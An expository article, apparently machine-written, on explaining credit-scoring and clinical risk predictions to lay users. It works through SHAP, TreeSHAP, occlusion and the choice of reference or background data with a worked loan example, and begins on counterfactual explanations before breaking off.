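# Explaining credit and medical predictions to lay users with SHAP and counterfactuals

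## Scores, explanations and the people who receive them

Lenders use statistical models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and doctors use them to estimate whether a patient has or will develop a disease. These models take in facts about a person and return a number. A lender may refuse a mortgage or a doctor may order an endoscopy based on that number, so regulators and the people affected want an explanation for it. The research field that tries to provide these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

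Two kinds of method are commonly used to explain a single prediction. A feature attribution gives each fact about the person a number showing how much it contributed to the prediction. SHAP, the best-known family of attribution methods, calculates these numbers using Shapley values, a formula from game theory. A counterfactual explanation describes changes to those facts that would have produced a different result.

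SHAP and counterfactual explanations can each fail in three ways. The explanation may not accurately describe the model, a property researchers call faithfulness. People may not understand it, or they may understand it but be unable to act on it. Evidence on one of these points does not settle the other two, because people may be confused by a faithful chart or easily follow a sentence that misdescribes the model.

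### From features to a decision

In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) built a small credit model from real credit files. The model predicts whether a person will miss a scheduled payment within the next 12 months. Its features, or inputs, include yearly income, total credit card limit and the number of debt collection accounts opened against the person in the past two years.

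Clinical models work the same way. QCancer is a British formula for estimating cancer risk. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) uses the part that covers cancers of the stomach and gullet, which takes fifteen features, including age, sex, smoking, body mass index and a list of symptoms. One of the paper's fictitious patients, Joyce Acorn, is a 65-year-old heavy smoker who has indigestion, has lost her appetite and finds it hard to swallow. The formula puts her risk at 31.90%.

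A predicted risk describes a group of people. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of women with a predicted cancer risk of 30%. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match the rates doctors later observe, about 30 of every 100 such women will turn out to have cancer, but a woman can't tell from her predicted risk whether she is one of them.

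Nor is it yet a decision. For that, someone has to choose a cut-off. Write f(x) for the model's output for a person with features x, and t for the cut-off. A lender whose model predicts repayment approves the loan when f(x) is at least t; a doctor whose model predicts disease treats or investigates when f(x) is at least t. (High numbers are good news in the first case and bad news in the second, a small trap for anyone who reads explanations of both.)

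Wynants and colleagues argue that the cut-off between low and high risk is not part of the model. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Suppose that operating on a benign tumour does 5 units of harm and operating on a malignant one brings 80 units of benefit. The cut-off with the best expected outcome is then the harm divided by the sum of harm and benefit, 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Choosing the cut-off with the fewest wrong classifications in the same data would give 31%, because that rule treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. At 6%, the model detects 98% of cancers and correctly classifies 61% of benign tumours; at 31%, the figures are 88% and 85%. A woman with a predicted risk of 20% is therefore high-risk under the first cut-off and low-risk under the second. Explaining how her features led to 20% does not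 explain why 20% counts as high.

In practice, institutions set these figures by weighing their consequences. Each bank chooses cut-off scores based on how much risk it will accept, according to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a handbook for US bank examiners. For suspected cancer, the guideline from NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England, generally recommends urgent referral or investigation when there is at least a 3% chance that cancer is causing the symptoms. Its developers wanted a figure below 5% so that doctors would find more cancers, and chose 3% after considering the financial costs and clinical drawbacks of the extra referrals.

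Cut-offs also differ in how strictly they determine the decision. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a literature review, cites a distinction between assistive rules, which only give the clinician a probability, and directive rules, which link the score to a test or treatment. The guidance on statins falls between the two. NICE tells doctors to estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke with the QRISK3 calculator and to offer a statin at 10% or more, but not to rule one out below 10% if the patient has an informed preference for it. Doctor and patient decide together after discussing benefits and harms. Credit varies in the same way. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a US credit scoring system may determine creditworthiness alone or alongside an evaluation of further information about the applicant,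 so a loan officer may or may not be involved before an applicant is refused.

### Who receives an explanation, and what for

A lay user is a person without training in machine learning. This includes loan applicants and patients, but also most clinicians and loan officers, whose expertise is in medicine or household finance. A cardiologist knows what high blood pressure does to an artery, but cannot tell from that whether a bar marked "+8" on a chart means eight percentage points, or whom the patient is being compared with. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that explanations often do not mean what a reader would intuitively expect, and that interpreting them correctly takes expert knowledge of the method. Subject knowledge may even mislead readers, because they can easily find a medical or financial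 reason for a number that only describes the model.

The explanation a person needs depends on their position. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a paper from IBM Research, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) suppose that a refused applicant wants the main reasons for the refusal and some idea of how to reverse it. This combines at least three different needs, and two of the test cases that Belton and colleagues wrote show how much they differ. In one, the lender's data include a debt collection account that the applicant never had. To correct this error, she needs little more than the values that went into the model. In another, the data are right, but the algorithm rejects a man who earns £180,000 and uses 11% of his available credit, because its decision depends only on debt collections. A list of his data will not show him that. To contest the decision, he has to learn which features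 counted and judge for himself that the logic is poor.

The applicant's remaining goal is to get a better result next time. Researchers use the word recourse for a change a person can make that would reverse an unfavourable decision. Günther and colleagues give the example of an applicant who wonders whether earning more in future would be enough to get the loan.

A loan officer instead has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation. Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer earlier applicants who resembled the current one and were also approved. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) instead recommends giving the officer the key features behind the decision, so that the officer can form a view and dispute the result. Clinicians face a similar choice, but the stakes are higher and they usually have information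 the model lacks, such as how ill the patient looks. They may also want to know how a change in the patient's blood pressure would affect the prediction.

Patients often have to make a decision themselves, such as whether to take a statin. For them, the wording of the cut-off is itself a kind of explanation, and NICE's *Quality statement 3* rewords the 10% rule for the public as "a 1 in 10 chance or more". Patients can also spot a wrong input, such as being listed as a smoker years after quitting, and can change some features but not others, especially age.

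*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues that cast doubt on the assumption that recipients of explanations fall into neatly separate groups. A family doctor, for example, may read a risk chart and then have to explain it to the patient.

Researchers can ask people directly whether an explanation meets a particular need. The survey for *Explanation Navigator* (2026) introduces participants to Emily, a fictional applicant whose request for a higher credit limit an AI system declined, giving her a score of 36. A chart beside her profile, headed "What affected your score", shows the contribution of each factor. Participants later see new applicants with similar charts and judge whether each chart contains enough information to answer particular questions about the result. This test would be useful for any explanation, because readers who do not notice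 that an answer is missing are likely to invent one.

### One prediction or the whole model

Arya and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it describes the whole model's behaviour. A bank executive who wants assurance that the model generally relies on sensible factors needs a global explanation. An applicant needs a local one, and the wrong kind can mislead. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical credit model that gives income half the weight overall, but credit history decided one particular case. Telling that applicant that income counts most would be accurate about the model but would not explain the decision she received. Her own explanation, in turn, would not show how the model treats anyone else.

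Some models are simple enough to explain by reading them directly. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists linear models, where each feature has a visible coefficient, and decision trees, where a reader can follow the branches. Belton and colleagues used a decision tree as their credit model and showed one group in their experiment its actual rule, of the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept". For other models, analysts run a second procedure after training to produce an explanation. Such explanations, which include SHAP and counterfactuals, are called post hoc. Unlike a rule copied accurately from the model, a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe it, so its faithfulness needs checking.

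Even readable models can need further explanation. QCancer is a regression formula, about as transparent as risk models get, but Rago and colleagues still computed post-hoc attributions for it. Its fifteen coefficients may be readable to a statistician but are not much use to Joyce Acorn.

### Four things that experiments measure

Self-reported understanding is how well people say they understand, which Rago and colleagues measured on a scale from 0 to 10. Other health studies, collected in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "Explanations are easily understandable."

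Objective comprehension is understanding measured by questions or tasks with right answers. These tasks vary a good deal in what they demand. One study in the same review asked which three factors had most influenced a cancer diagnosis, which a reader can answer by finding the three longest bars. Rago and colleagues set a harder task, in which participants had to pick the correct description of what a feature's percentage meant in their chart from four options. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used forward simulation, in which people see an explanation and have to predict the model's output. They treat success as evidence of understanding but don't assume that any single ability captures all of it. A person can find the longest bar without knowing what its length represents, so readers need to know which task was used to interpret a claim that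 people "understood" an explanation.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation. Researchers usually measure it with ratings. Checking what people rated is useful because trust in an explanation, which Rago and colleagues asked about, is different from trust in the model.

Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Experimenters often observe reliance by having people decide twice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged a loan application from eleven features, saw the AI's prediction (with explanations in most conditions), and could then change their decision.

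*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) scores such data with two ratios, both restricted to cases where the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right. The first is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right. The second is how often the person keeps their own answer when they are right. Suppose a loan officer disagrees with the model 20 times. The model is right in 12 of these cases and she switches in 9 of them, for a ratio of 0.75. She is right in the other 8 and keeps her answer in 2, for a ratio of 0.25. She switches 75% of the time whether the model is right or wrong, so she relies on it heavily but does not distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

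There are good reasons to expect the four measures to give different results. Someone who confidently misreads a chart will report understanding it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites an earlier review's caution that lay people's satisfaction may not reflect the quality of an explanation. Better understanding can also lower trust, because a person who learns that a model ignores income has reason to trust it less. As for trust and reliance, Raees and Papangelis point out that people may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust one merely because it agrees with them.

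The gap between understanding an explanation and relying appropriately on the prediction is perhaps the hardest to close. Joyce Acorn's doctor could understand exactly how the formula produced 31.90% and still not know whether to believe it for this patient. To decide, the doctor needs information from outside the explanation, such as an examination finding that the formula leaves out.

### A loan application in eight rows

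In an invented example simple enough to work out by hand, a lender's model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, in per cent, and the lender approves applicants who score 70 or above. The lender rejects one applicant, who scores 44. The explanation compares this applicant with a reference applicant, who scores 90. (In an attribution, the reference is the person or group with whom the method compares the case. It is also called the baseline or background data.) The two applicants are alike except that the rejected one has a missed payment (M), high card use (U) and a low income (I).

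| Differences from the reference applicant | Chance of repayment (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the reference applicant) | 90 |
| M: missed payment | 80 |
| U: high card use | 80 |
| I: low income | 84 |
| M and U | 50 |
| M and I | 74 |
| U and I | 74 |
| M, U and I (the refused applicant) | 44 |

Only the first and last rows describe the two applicants. The six rows between them describe hypothetical people, and the lender may never have met anyone like them. The model still returns a number for each one because it accepts any combination of features.

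## How SHAP and TreeSHAP divide a prediction among its inputs

The refused applicant in the eight-row table scores 46 points below the reference applicant, and a feature attribution has to divide those points among the missed payment, the high card use and the low income. The low income takes off 6 points whatever the other two values are. The other two features interact. A missed payment lowers the score by 10 points when card use is low and by 30 when it is high, and high card use lowers it by 10 points without a missed payment and by 30 with one. How to divide their combined 40 points is therefore a matter of convention, and SHAP follows one such convention.

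### An average over all orders

The Shapley calculation changes the reference applicant's features to the refused applicant's, one at a time, and records how far the score moves at each step. How far a feature moves the score depends on which features have already changed, so its Shapley value is the average of its effect over every possible order.

| Order of changes | Missed payment (M) | Card use (U) | Income (I) |
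|---|---|---|---|
| M, U, I | −10 | −30 | −6 |
| M, I, U | −10 | −30 | −6 |
| U, M, I | −30 | −10 | −6 |
| U, I, M | −30 | −10 | −6 |
| I, M, U | −10 | −30 | −6 |
| I, U, M | −30 | −10 | −6 |
| Average | −20 | −20 | −6 |

Each order starts at 90 and ends at 44, so each row adds up to −46, and so do the averages.

The usual formula gives the same result but groups the orders by which features have already changed:

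φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, N is the set of all n features, and S is any set of features that leaves out i, with |S| the number of features in it. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference values. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when feature i also takes the applicant's value. An exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For card use, S can be empty, {M}, {I} or {M, I}, and the sum is ⅓(−10) + ⅙(−30) + ⅙(−10) + ⅓(−30) = −20.

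Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Others had already applied it to prediction models before Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that six existing explanation methods all rewrite a prediction as a base value plus one number per feature, and proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The base value and the features' numbers must add up to the prediction (local accuracy). An absent feature must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature has at least as large an effect as before, whichever other features are present, its number must not fall (consistency).

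An older method for dividing a tree's prediction among its inputs is not consistent. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give the example of a disease model in which risk is 80 for people with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. If each of the four combinations of symptoms is equally common, the average risk is 20. The older method follows a patient's path down the tree and credits each split with the change in average risk there. For a patient with both symptoms, a tree that splits on fever first gives fever 20 and cough 40. If the model is changed to add 10 points of risk for everyone who coughs, the new tree splits on cough first, and the method gives cough 25 and fever 40. Cough's credit has fallen from 40 to 25 even though cough now matters more to the model. The same change raises cough's Shapley value from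 30 to 35 and leaves fever's at 30.

The same paper reports a small test of whether the formula matches intuition. The researchers showed the first of these trees to 34 people not selected for machine learning expertise and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough. The most common answer was an even split. This mildly supports the formula as a way of sharing credit between two features with identical roles, but nobody in the study had to interpret a finished Shapley value, which applicants and patients have to do.

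### Occlusion, and why −20 can be worth 30

Occlusion is a simpler attribution method. It sets one of the refused applicant's features to its reference value, leaves the rest alone and subtracts the new score from the original. Without the missed payment the applicant would score 74, so the missed payment gets 44 − 74 = −30. Card use also gets −30, and income gets 44 − 50 = −6. These add up to −66, which overstates the gap by 20 points. Together, a missed payment and high card use lower the score by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and removing either one removes the extra 20. Occlusion therefore counts those points twice, while the Shapley formula splits them equally between the two features.

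Fixing card use would add 30 points to this applicant's score, even though the SHAP value for card use is −20. An applicant who reads that value as a gain of 20 points would add 20 to 44 and get 64, below the cut-off of 70, and may conclude that lower card use would not be enough. In fact, the model would return 74 and the lender would approve the loan. The SHAP value is smaller in size because half of the orders in the average change card use while the payment record is still clean, and this applicant's record is not. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the effect of changing one input is just one of the quantities in the average.

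SHAP and occlusion agree when features do not interact, as they do for income. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, and occlusion against the average gives the same number.

Clinical risk formulas can be much further from this tidy case. Rago and colleagues calculated occlusion values for Joyce Acorn, whose cancer risk QCancer puts at 31.90%. Difficulty swallowing gets 30.8 percentage points, age 28.7, indigestion 22.1, smoking 17.7, loss of appetite 11.3 and body mass index −2.2. Each value is correct by itself. If she could swallow normally, for example, the formula would give her a risk of about 1%. But the values add up to about 108 points, and a risk cannot increase by more than 100. With interactions this strong, one number per feature cannot both add up to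 the prediction and give the effect of changing that feature.

One response is to report SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues proposed in the 2018 paper. These separate a feature's own effect from its joint effects with other features. For the refused applicant, the missed payment and card use get −10 each, income gets −6, and the pair of missed payment and card use gets −20. A reader can work out that fixing card use would add 10 + 20 = 30 points. But the explanation can become long, since fifteen features make 105 pairs. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) keeps the joint effects but doesn't automatically split each one evenly between its features. It changes the feature values in many small steps instead of one jump, so each feature's share depends on how the model behaves in between.

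### The reference decides the reasons

All these values compare the applicant with somebody who scores 90. Suppose the lender instead chooses a reference applicant who also has high card use and scores 80. The gap is now 36 points, and the values are −30 for the missed payment, −6 for income and 0 for card use, even though reducing card use would still raise the score to 74 and reverse the refusal. A lender that takes its reason codes (the standard phrases in a refusal notice) from the largest values would name card use with the first reference but not with the second. Both sets of values are true of the model, because each explains the gap between 44 and a different reference score.

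Most SHAP software compares the case with a set of people, called the background data, and averages the results. If the set consisted of these two reference applicants, the values would be −25, −10 and −6, measured from an average score of 85. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) prefers the average prediction as a starting point because any single reference case can be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no possible person with the average score, so nobody may think to ask "why this and not the average?" A more practical concern is that a refused applicant presumably wants to know how to resemble the people the lender approved, but the average over all applicants includes others it refused.

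In medicine, a choice of reference that looks like common sense can still shape the result. Rago and colleagues compare each patient with a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker of the same sex. Sex therefore gets a value of zero for every patient, although it is one of the formula's inputs. Joyce Acorn's age gets a large value because she is 65 and the reference is 40. If the reference were a healthy 65-year-old, her age would get zero, and the explanation shown to her doctor would consist almost entirely of smoking and symptoms.

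### TreeSHAP step by step

The table needs eight rows for three features, 32,768 for fifteen and about 10³⁰ for a hundred, so nobody can calculate Shapley values for a model with many features by filling it in. Lundberg and Lee first addressed this problem with Kernel SHAP, which works with any model. It runs the model on a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. TreeSHAP gives exact values, but only for decision trees and for models that add up or average many trees, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) first described TreeSHAP. *Explainable AI for Trees*, a 2019 preprint by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues that was published in a journal in 2020, gives the fullest account.

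Two small trees can reproduce the loan model. One splits on missed payments and then on card use, and its four end points, or leaves, hold the values 90, 80, 80 and 50. The other splits on income, and its two leaves hold 0 and −6. The model adds the two trees' results. An input's Shapley value for the model is likewise the sum of its Shapley values for the two trees, so TreeSHAP can compute them for each tree separately and then add them.

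Suppose the lender trained the model on 100 applicants. Eighty had no missed payment, and 60 of those had low card use. The other 20 had missed a payment, and only 5 of those had low card use. The tree stores these counts at its branches. To find v(S) for a set of features S, we start at the top of the tree. If S contains the feature at a split, we follow the branch that fits the applicant. Otherwise, we follow both branches and weight their results by the share of training applicants who went each way. When S is empty, the first tree returns the average over everyone, 81.5. With only the missed payment in S, it returns 57.5; with only card use, 74; with both, 50. The Shapley formula then gives −24 for the missed payment and −7.5 for card use.

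Repeating this walk for every possible S would take as long as filling in the table. TreeSHAP walks through the tree once for all the sets together:

1. At each split, the sets that contain the split's feature continue down the applicant's branch only. The remaining sets go down both branches in proportion to the training counts.
2. Along the way, the algorithm records what proportion of the sets reaches each branch. It keeps a separate tally for each size of set, because the weight in the Shapley formula depends on |S|.
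3. If the tree splits on the same feature a second time, the algorithm first undoes the earlier entry, so that the feature counts once.
4. At a leaf, it removes each feature on the path from the tally in turn, which shows how much of the leaf's value to credit to that feature.

The running time follows from these steps. Let T be the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the largest number of splits on any path. A leaf has at most D features above it, and removing each one means updating a tally of up to about D entries, so the bound is about D² operations per leaf and T × L × D² for the model. The total number of features hardly matters because, as *QuadraSHAP* (2026) explains, a feature that the tree never tests on the way to a leaf doesn't affect that leaf's contribution. For 1,000 trees of depth 10, the bound is roughly 100 million operations, however many features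 the model has. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues computed one explanation for a model of this size with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced D² to D.

The version above is path-dependent: it fills in missing features from the counts along the tree's paths. The interventional version fills them in from real people in the background data. For each background person, it runs the tree on a mixture of the applicant's values for the features in S and the background person's values for the rest. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) explains that the algorithm can skip any leaf that no mixture of the two people can reach. The running time scales with T × L times the number of background people, and Lundberg and colleagues used 200 in their experiments.

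With the same 100 training applicants as background data, and 30 of them on low incomes, the versions compare as follows.

| Version | Missed payment | Card use | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference applicant scoring 90 | −20 | −20 | −6 | −46 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | −24 | −7.5 | −4.2 | −35.7 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | −18 | −13.5 | −4.2 | −35.7 |

The two TreeSHAP versions give different results because missed payments and high card use tend to occur together. Among training applicants with a missed payment, 75% also had high card use, against 35% overall. The path-dependent version uses the 75% when it introduces the missed payment, so it attributes to the missed payment some of the harm done by the high card use that usually comes with it. The interventional version still uses the 35%. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) confirms that the versions disagree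 whenever features are correlated. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) repeats the common shorthand that path-dependent values are "true to the data" and interventional ones "true to the model".

The shorthand makes the path-dependent version sound better than it is. If the first tree split on card use before missed payments, with the same four leaves, every applicant would get the same score, but the path-dependent values would become −14.6 for the missed payment and −16.9 for card use, which reverses their order. The interventional values would stay at −18 and −13.5. The path-dependent method relies on the proportions stored in a particular tree, which only partly match the proportions in the data. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) cites an email in which Lundberg says the implicit assumption is a distribution "generated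 by the tree".

The path-dependent and interventional versions are both called "SHAP values", and which one a chart shows may depend on the age of the software. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that the path-dependent version was the default in 2019 and that recent releases default to the interventional one.

### Why the values often come in log-odds

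The loan model adds percentages, but most boosted-tree models for yes-or-no outcomes add log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and convert the total into a probability at the end. They do this because a sum of hundreds of trees can be any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. A 90% chance of repayment is odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.20, and a 44% chance is log-odds of −0.24. TreeSHAP depends on adding trees together, so for these models it normally returns its values in log-odds.

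On that scale, the SHAP values from the eight rows of the loan table are −1.03 for the missed payment, −1.03 for card use and −0.37 for income. Together they lower the log-odds from 2.20 to −0.24 (apart from rounding), which 1/(1 + e^0.24) converts to the 44%. The values can't be converted to percentage points one by one, because the same −1.03 lowers a 90% chance by 14 points and a 50% chance by 24.

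The software also can't convert the values between scales after computing them by multiplying them all by the same number, because card use counts 3.3 times as much as income in percentage points but 2.8 times as much in log-odds. Lundberg and colleagues say there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for such a conversion, and they developed the interventional version partly to approximate it, one background person at a time. A lay user who sees "−1.03" next to "card use" is unlikely to guess any of this, so whoever prepares the explanation has to choose the scale beforehand.

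### Correlated features and people who cannot exist

The hypothetical people in the loan table could exist, but SHAP calculations can also include people who could not. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with a feature that is the product of two others. A lender's model might similarly use income, debt and the ratio between them. If the calculation replaces an applicant's income with somebody else's but keeps the applicant's debt and ratio, the three values can't all be true of one person. The model's output for this impossible person still goes into the average, even though the model has learned nothing about such cases. A developer could also manipulate the explanation by changing how the model behaves on impossible inputs, without affecting any real applicant.

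One fix is to fill in missing features only from people who resemble the applicant in the features already known. This is called the conditional version, and Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP this way, although their software approximated it by treating features as independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation, not the original definition, is correct. In their example, a model returns its first feature, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ignores a second feature that always equals the first. When both features are 1, the output is half a point above average. The interventional version gives the whole half-point to the first feature. The conditional version gives each feature a quarter-point, because the ignored feature's value reveals the first feature's value.

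Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in real data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten features, but the conditional version also gave non-zero values to the other seven. They found that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data was enough to make the conditional version give all ten features equal values. This happens when no other patient shares any of a patient's exact measurements, as can easily happen with continuous data, because any one feature then identifies the patient.

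An auditor can reasonably want to credit features that a model doesn't use. Kumar and colleagues cite the view that a feature matters if the model could reconstruct it from others, which would help to expose a lender that ignores ethnicity but relies on postcodes that stand in for it. In a letter to a refused applicant, however, a conditional attribution could list a fact that the model never used as a reason for the refusal. Janzing and colleagues separate a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program, and treat attribution as a question about what the program does when those numbers change. This seems the better question for explaining a decision that a program has already made, even if it involves some unrealistic combinations of inputs.

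It does not settle the choice, which Kumar and colleagues call a catch-22 and which *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* still treats as open in 2026. Inconsistent use of the word "interventional" adds to the confusion. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for a method that fills in features by following the causal links between them, whereas interventional TreeSHAP cuts the links between the features it keeps and those it replaces.

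Duplicated information also causes a problem for the conditional version. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature changes the attributions even if the model's predictions stay the same for all real people. In the simplest case, without interactions, an attribution of −20 splits into two of −10, which may both rank below a −15 that used to come second.

### One formula, several Shapley values

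Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are unique for a given v(S). Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this does not make SHAP the only correct attribution, because different choices of v(S) give very different results. They prefer the version that uses a single reference case, as in the first loan calculation. This version always gives zero to features the model does not use and has its own uniqueness proof, but someone still has to choose the reference case.

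They also object that averaging over a population can give different credit to features that the model treats identically. Suppose a model adds two independent features, and a person has the same value for both. The feature for which that value is rarer gets more credit. Janzing and colleagues reply that the feature further from its average should get more credit because it contributes more to an unusual result. In the loan example, a missed payment and high card use have identical effects on the score, but their interventional values are −18 and −13.5 because fewer applicants have missed a payment. Few applicants would suspect that a bar on their chart is longer because of other people's payment records. Which view is right depends on whether the reader wants to know what is unusual about the case or what the model penalises.

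### What an attribution cannot reveal

Even with a single feature, and so no choice of order, a Shapley value can mislead people about how changing the feature would affect the score. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a score equals 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the population. A person with x = 1 has the maximum score of 2, while the average score is 0, so the Shapley value for x is +2. Any change to x would lower this person's score, although a reader could naturally take the +2 to mean that a higher x would raise it.

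In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that SHAP shares this weakness with every attribution method that is complete, meaning that the values sum to the difference from the baseline, and linear, meaning that a feature without interactions gets the value it would get alone. Suppose someone uses a feature's value to judge how the model behaves for inputs close to a person's own, such as whether slightly more income would raise or lower the score. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, no rule for reading the value is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

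SHAP values account for the whole difference between a prediction and the baseline, so they don't show how a small change in an input would affect the prediction. Suppose two models use only income. Both give 60 to an applicant on £30,000 and 80 to a reference applicant on £50,000, so income's SHAP value is −20 in both. In the first model, the score rises steadily between the two incomes. In the second, it falls until £35,000 and then climbs. A £2,000 raise would therefore increase the applicant's score in the first model but lower it in the second.

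This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply to linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the claim on neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They used SHAP values to predict whether raising a feature slightly would increase the output more than lowering it. For almost all datasets, the predictions were close to chance. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably.

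Their proof uses functions made of straight-line pieces, which tree models can only approximate in steps. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) cover trees directly in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model might be, and prove that SHAP fails this test for decision trees without further assumptions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that for some models, exact Shapley values are zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one.

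This matters less if the lender builds its model so that more income never lowers the score. The model with the dip is then impossible, and the direction of income's effect is no longer in doubt, though its size still is. To find the size, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again on changed inputs. Ruling out every small effect can take many runs, about 20,000 in their example with ten features, but one run is enough to answer an applicant who asks about one particular change. The lender can lower the card use in the application, run the model and read off the new score, 74.

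Retraining a model can also change the order in which SHAP ranks correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two such features matter equally, some equally accurate models rank them in opposite orders, and in simulations the order flipped about half the time. Switching to conditional values did not help. An applicant refused in March and again in April could therefore receive the same two reasons in a different order just because the lender had retrained its model.

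The constructive replies mostly add information to the values or make them less detailed. Günther and colleagues (2026) propose that the provider attach an explanation card. For SHAP, the card presents several explanations to show how stable the values are, and states whether they can be connected to the prediction at all, which is impossible when interactions are strong. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and recommends giving one value to a whole group. If the missed payment and card use form a group, the refused applicant's values are −40 for the group and −6 for income, which add up to the gap of 46. Fixing both problems would also raise the score by exactly 40, to 84. But the applicant could not tell from the −40 that fixing either one would be enough to get the loan.

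## How counterfactual and contrastive explanations are found

When a loan applicant asks why a lender refused them, they usually mean why the lender refused them instead of approving them. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other and concluded that everyday why-questions have the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P, the fact, is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the person expected to happen. People mostly ask about events that surprise them, and an applicant who is surprised by a refusal must have expected an approval.

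Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since heat is a reason to do either. Lenders have an easier task than most explainers because they can usually assume that the foil is approval. They may still guess wrong, for instance if the applicant was offered a loan and wants to know why the interest rate isn't lower.

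An applicant might also ask why the lender refused her but approved her neighbour, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year. Miller lists contrasts between people and between times separately, and they need different calculations. An attribution that uses the neighbour as its single reference applicant answers the first question. "Why refused and not approved?" compares two outcomes for one applicant, and the usual answer is a counterfactual, which is a changed version of the application that the model would have approved.

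Such answers can be short. Miller notes that mentioning the animal's six legs is enough to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", whereas a complete explanation would also have to cover its eyes and wings. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds that a proper answer names a cause of the fact and a missing cause of the foil, as in, for example, "Your card use was high, and with low card use we would have approved you."

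### The nearest approved application

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for such an answer into a minimisation problem:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ the changed one, f(x′) the model's output for it and y′ the output the applicant wants. The first term is large when the output is far from y′, and the second grows as the application changes. The researchers solve the problem repeatedly, each time raising λ, the weight of the first term, until the output is close enough to y′. The search resembles training in reverse, because it adjusts the data while the model stays fixed.

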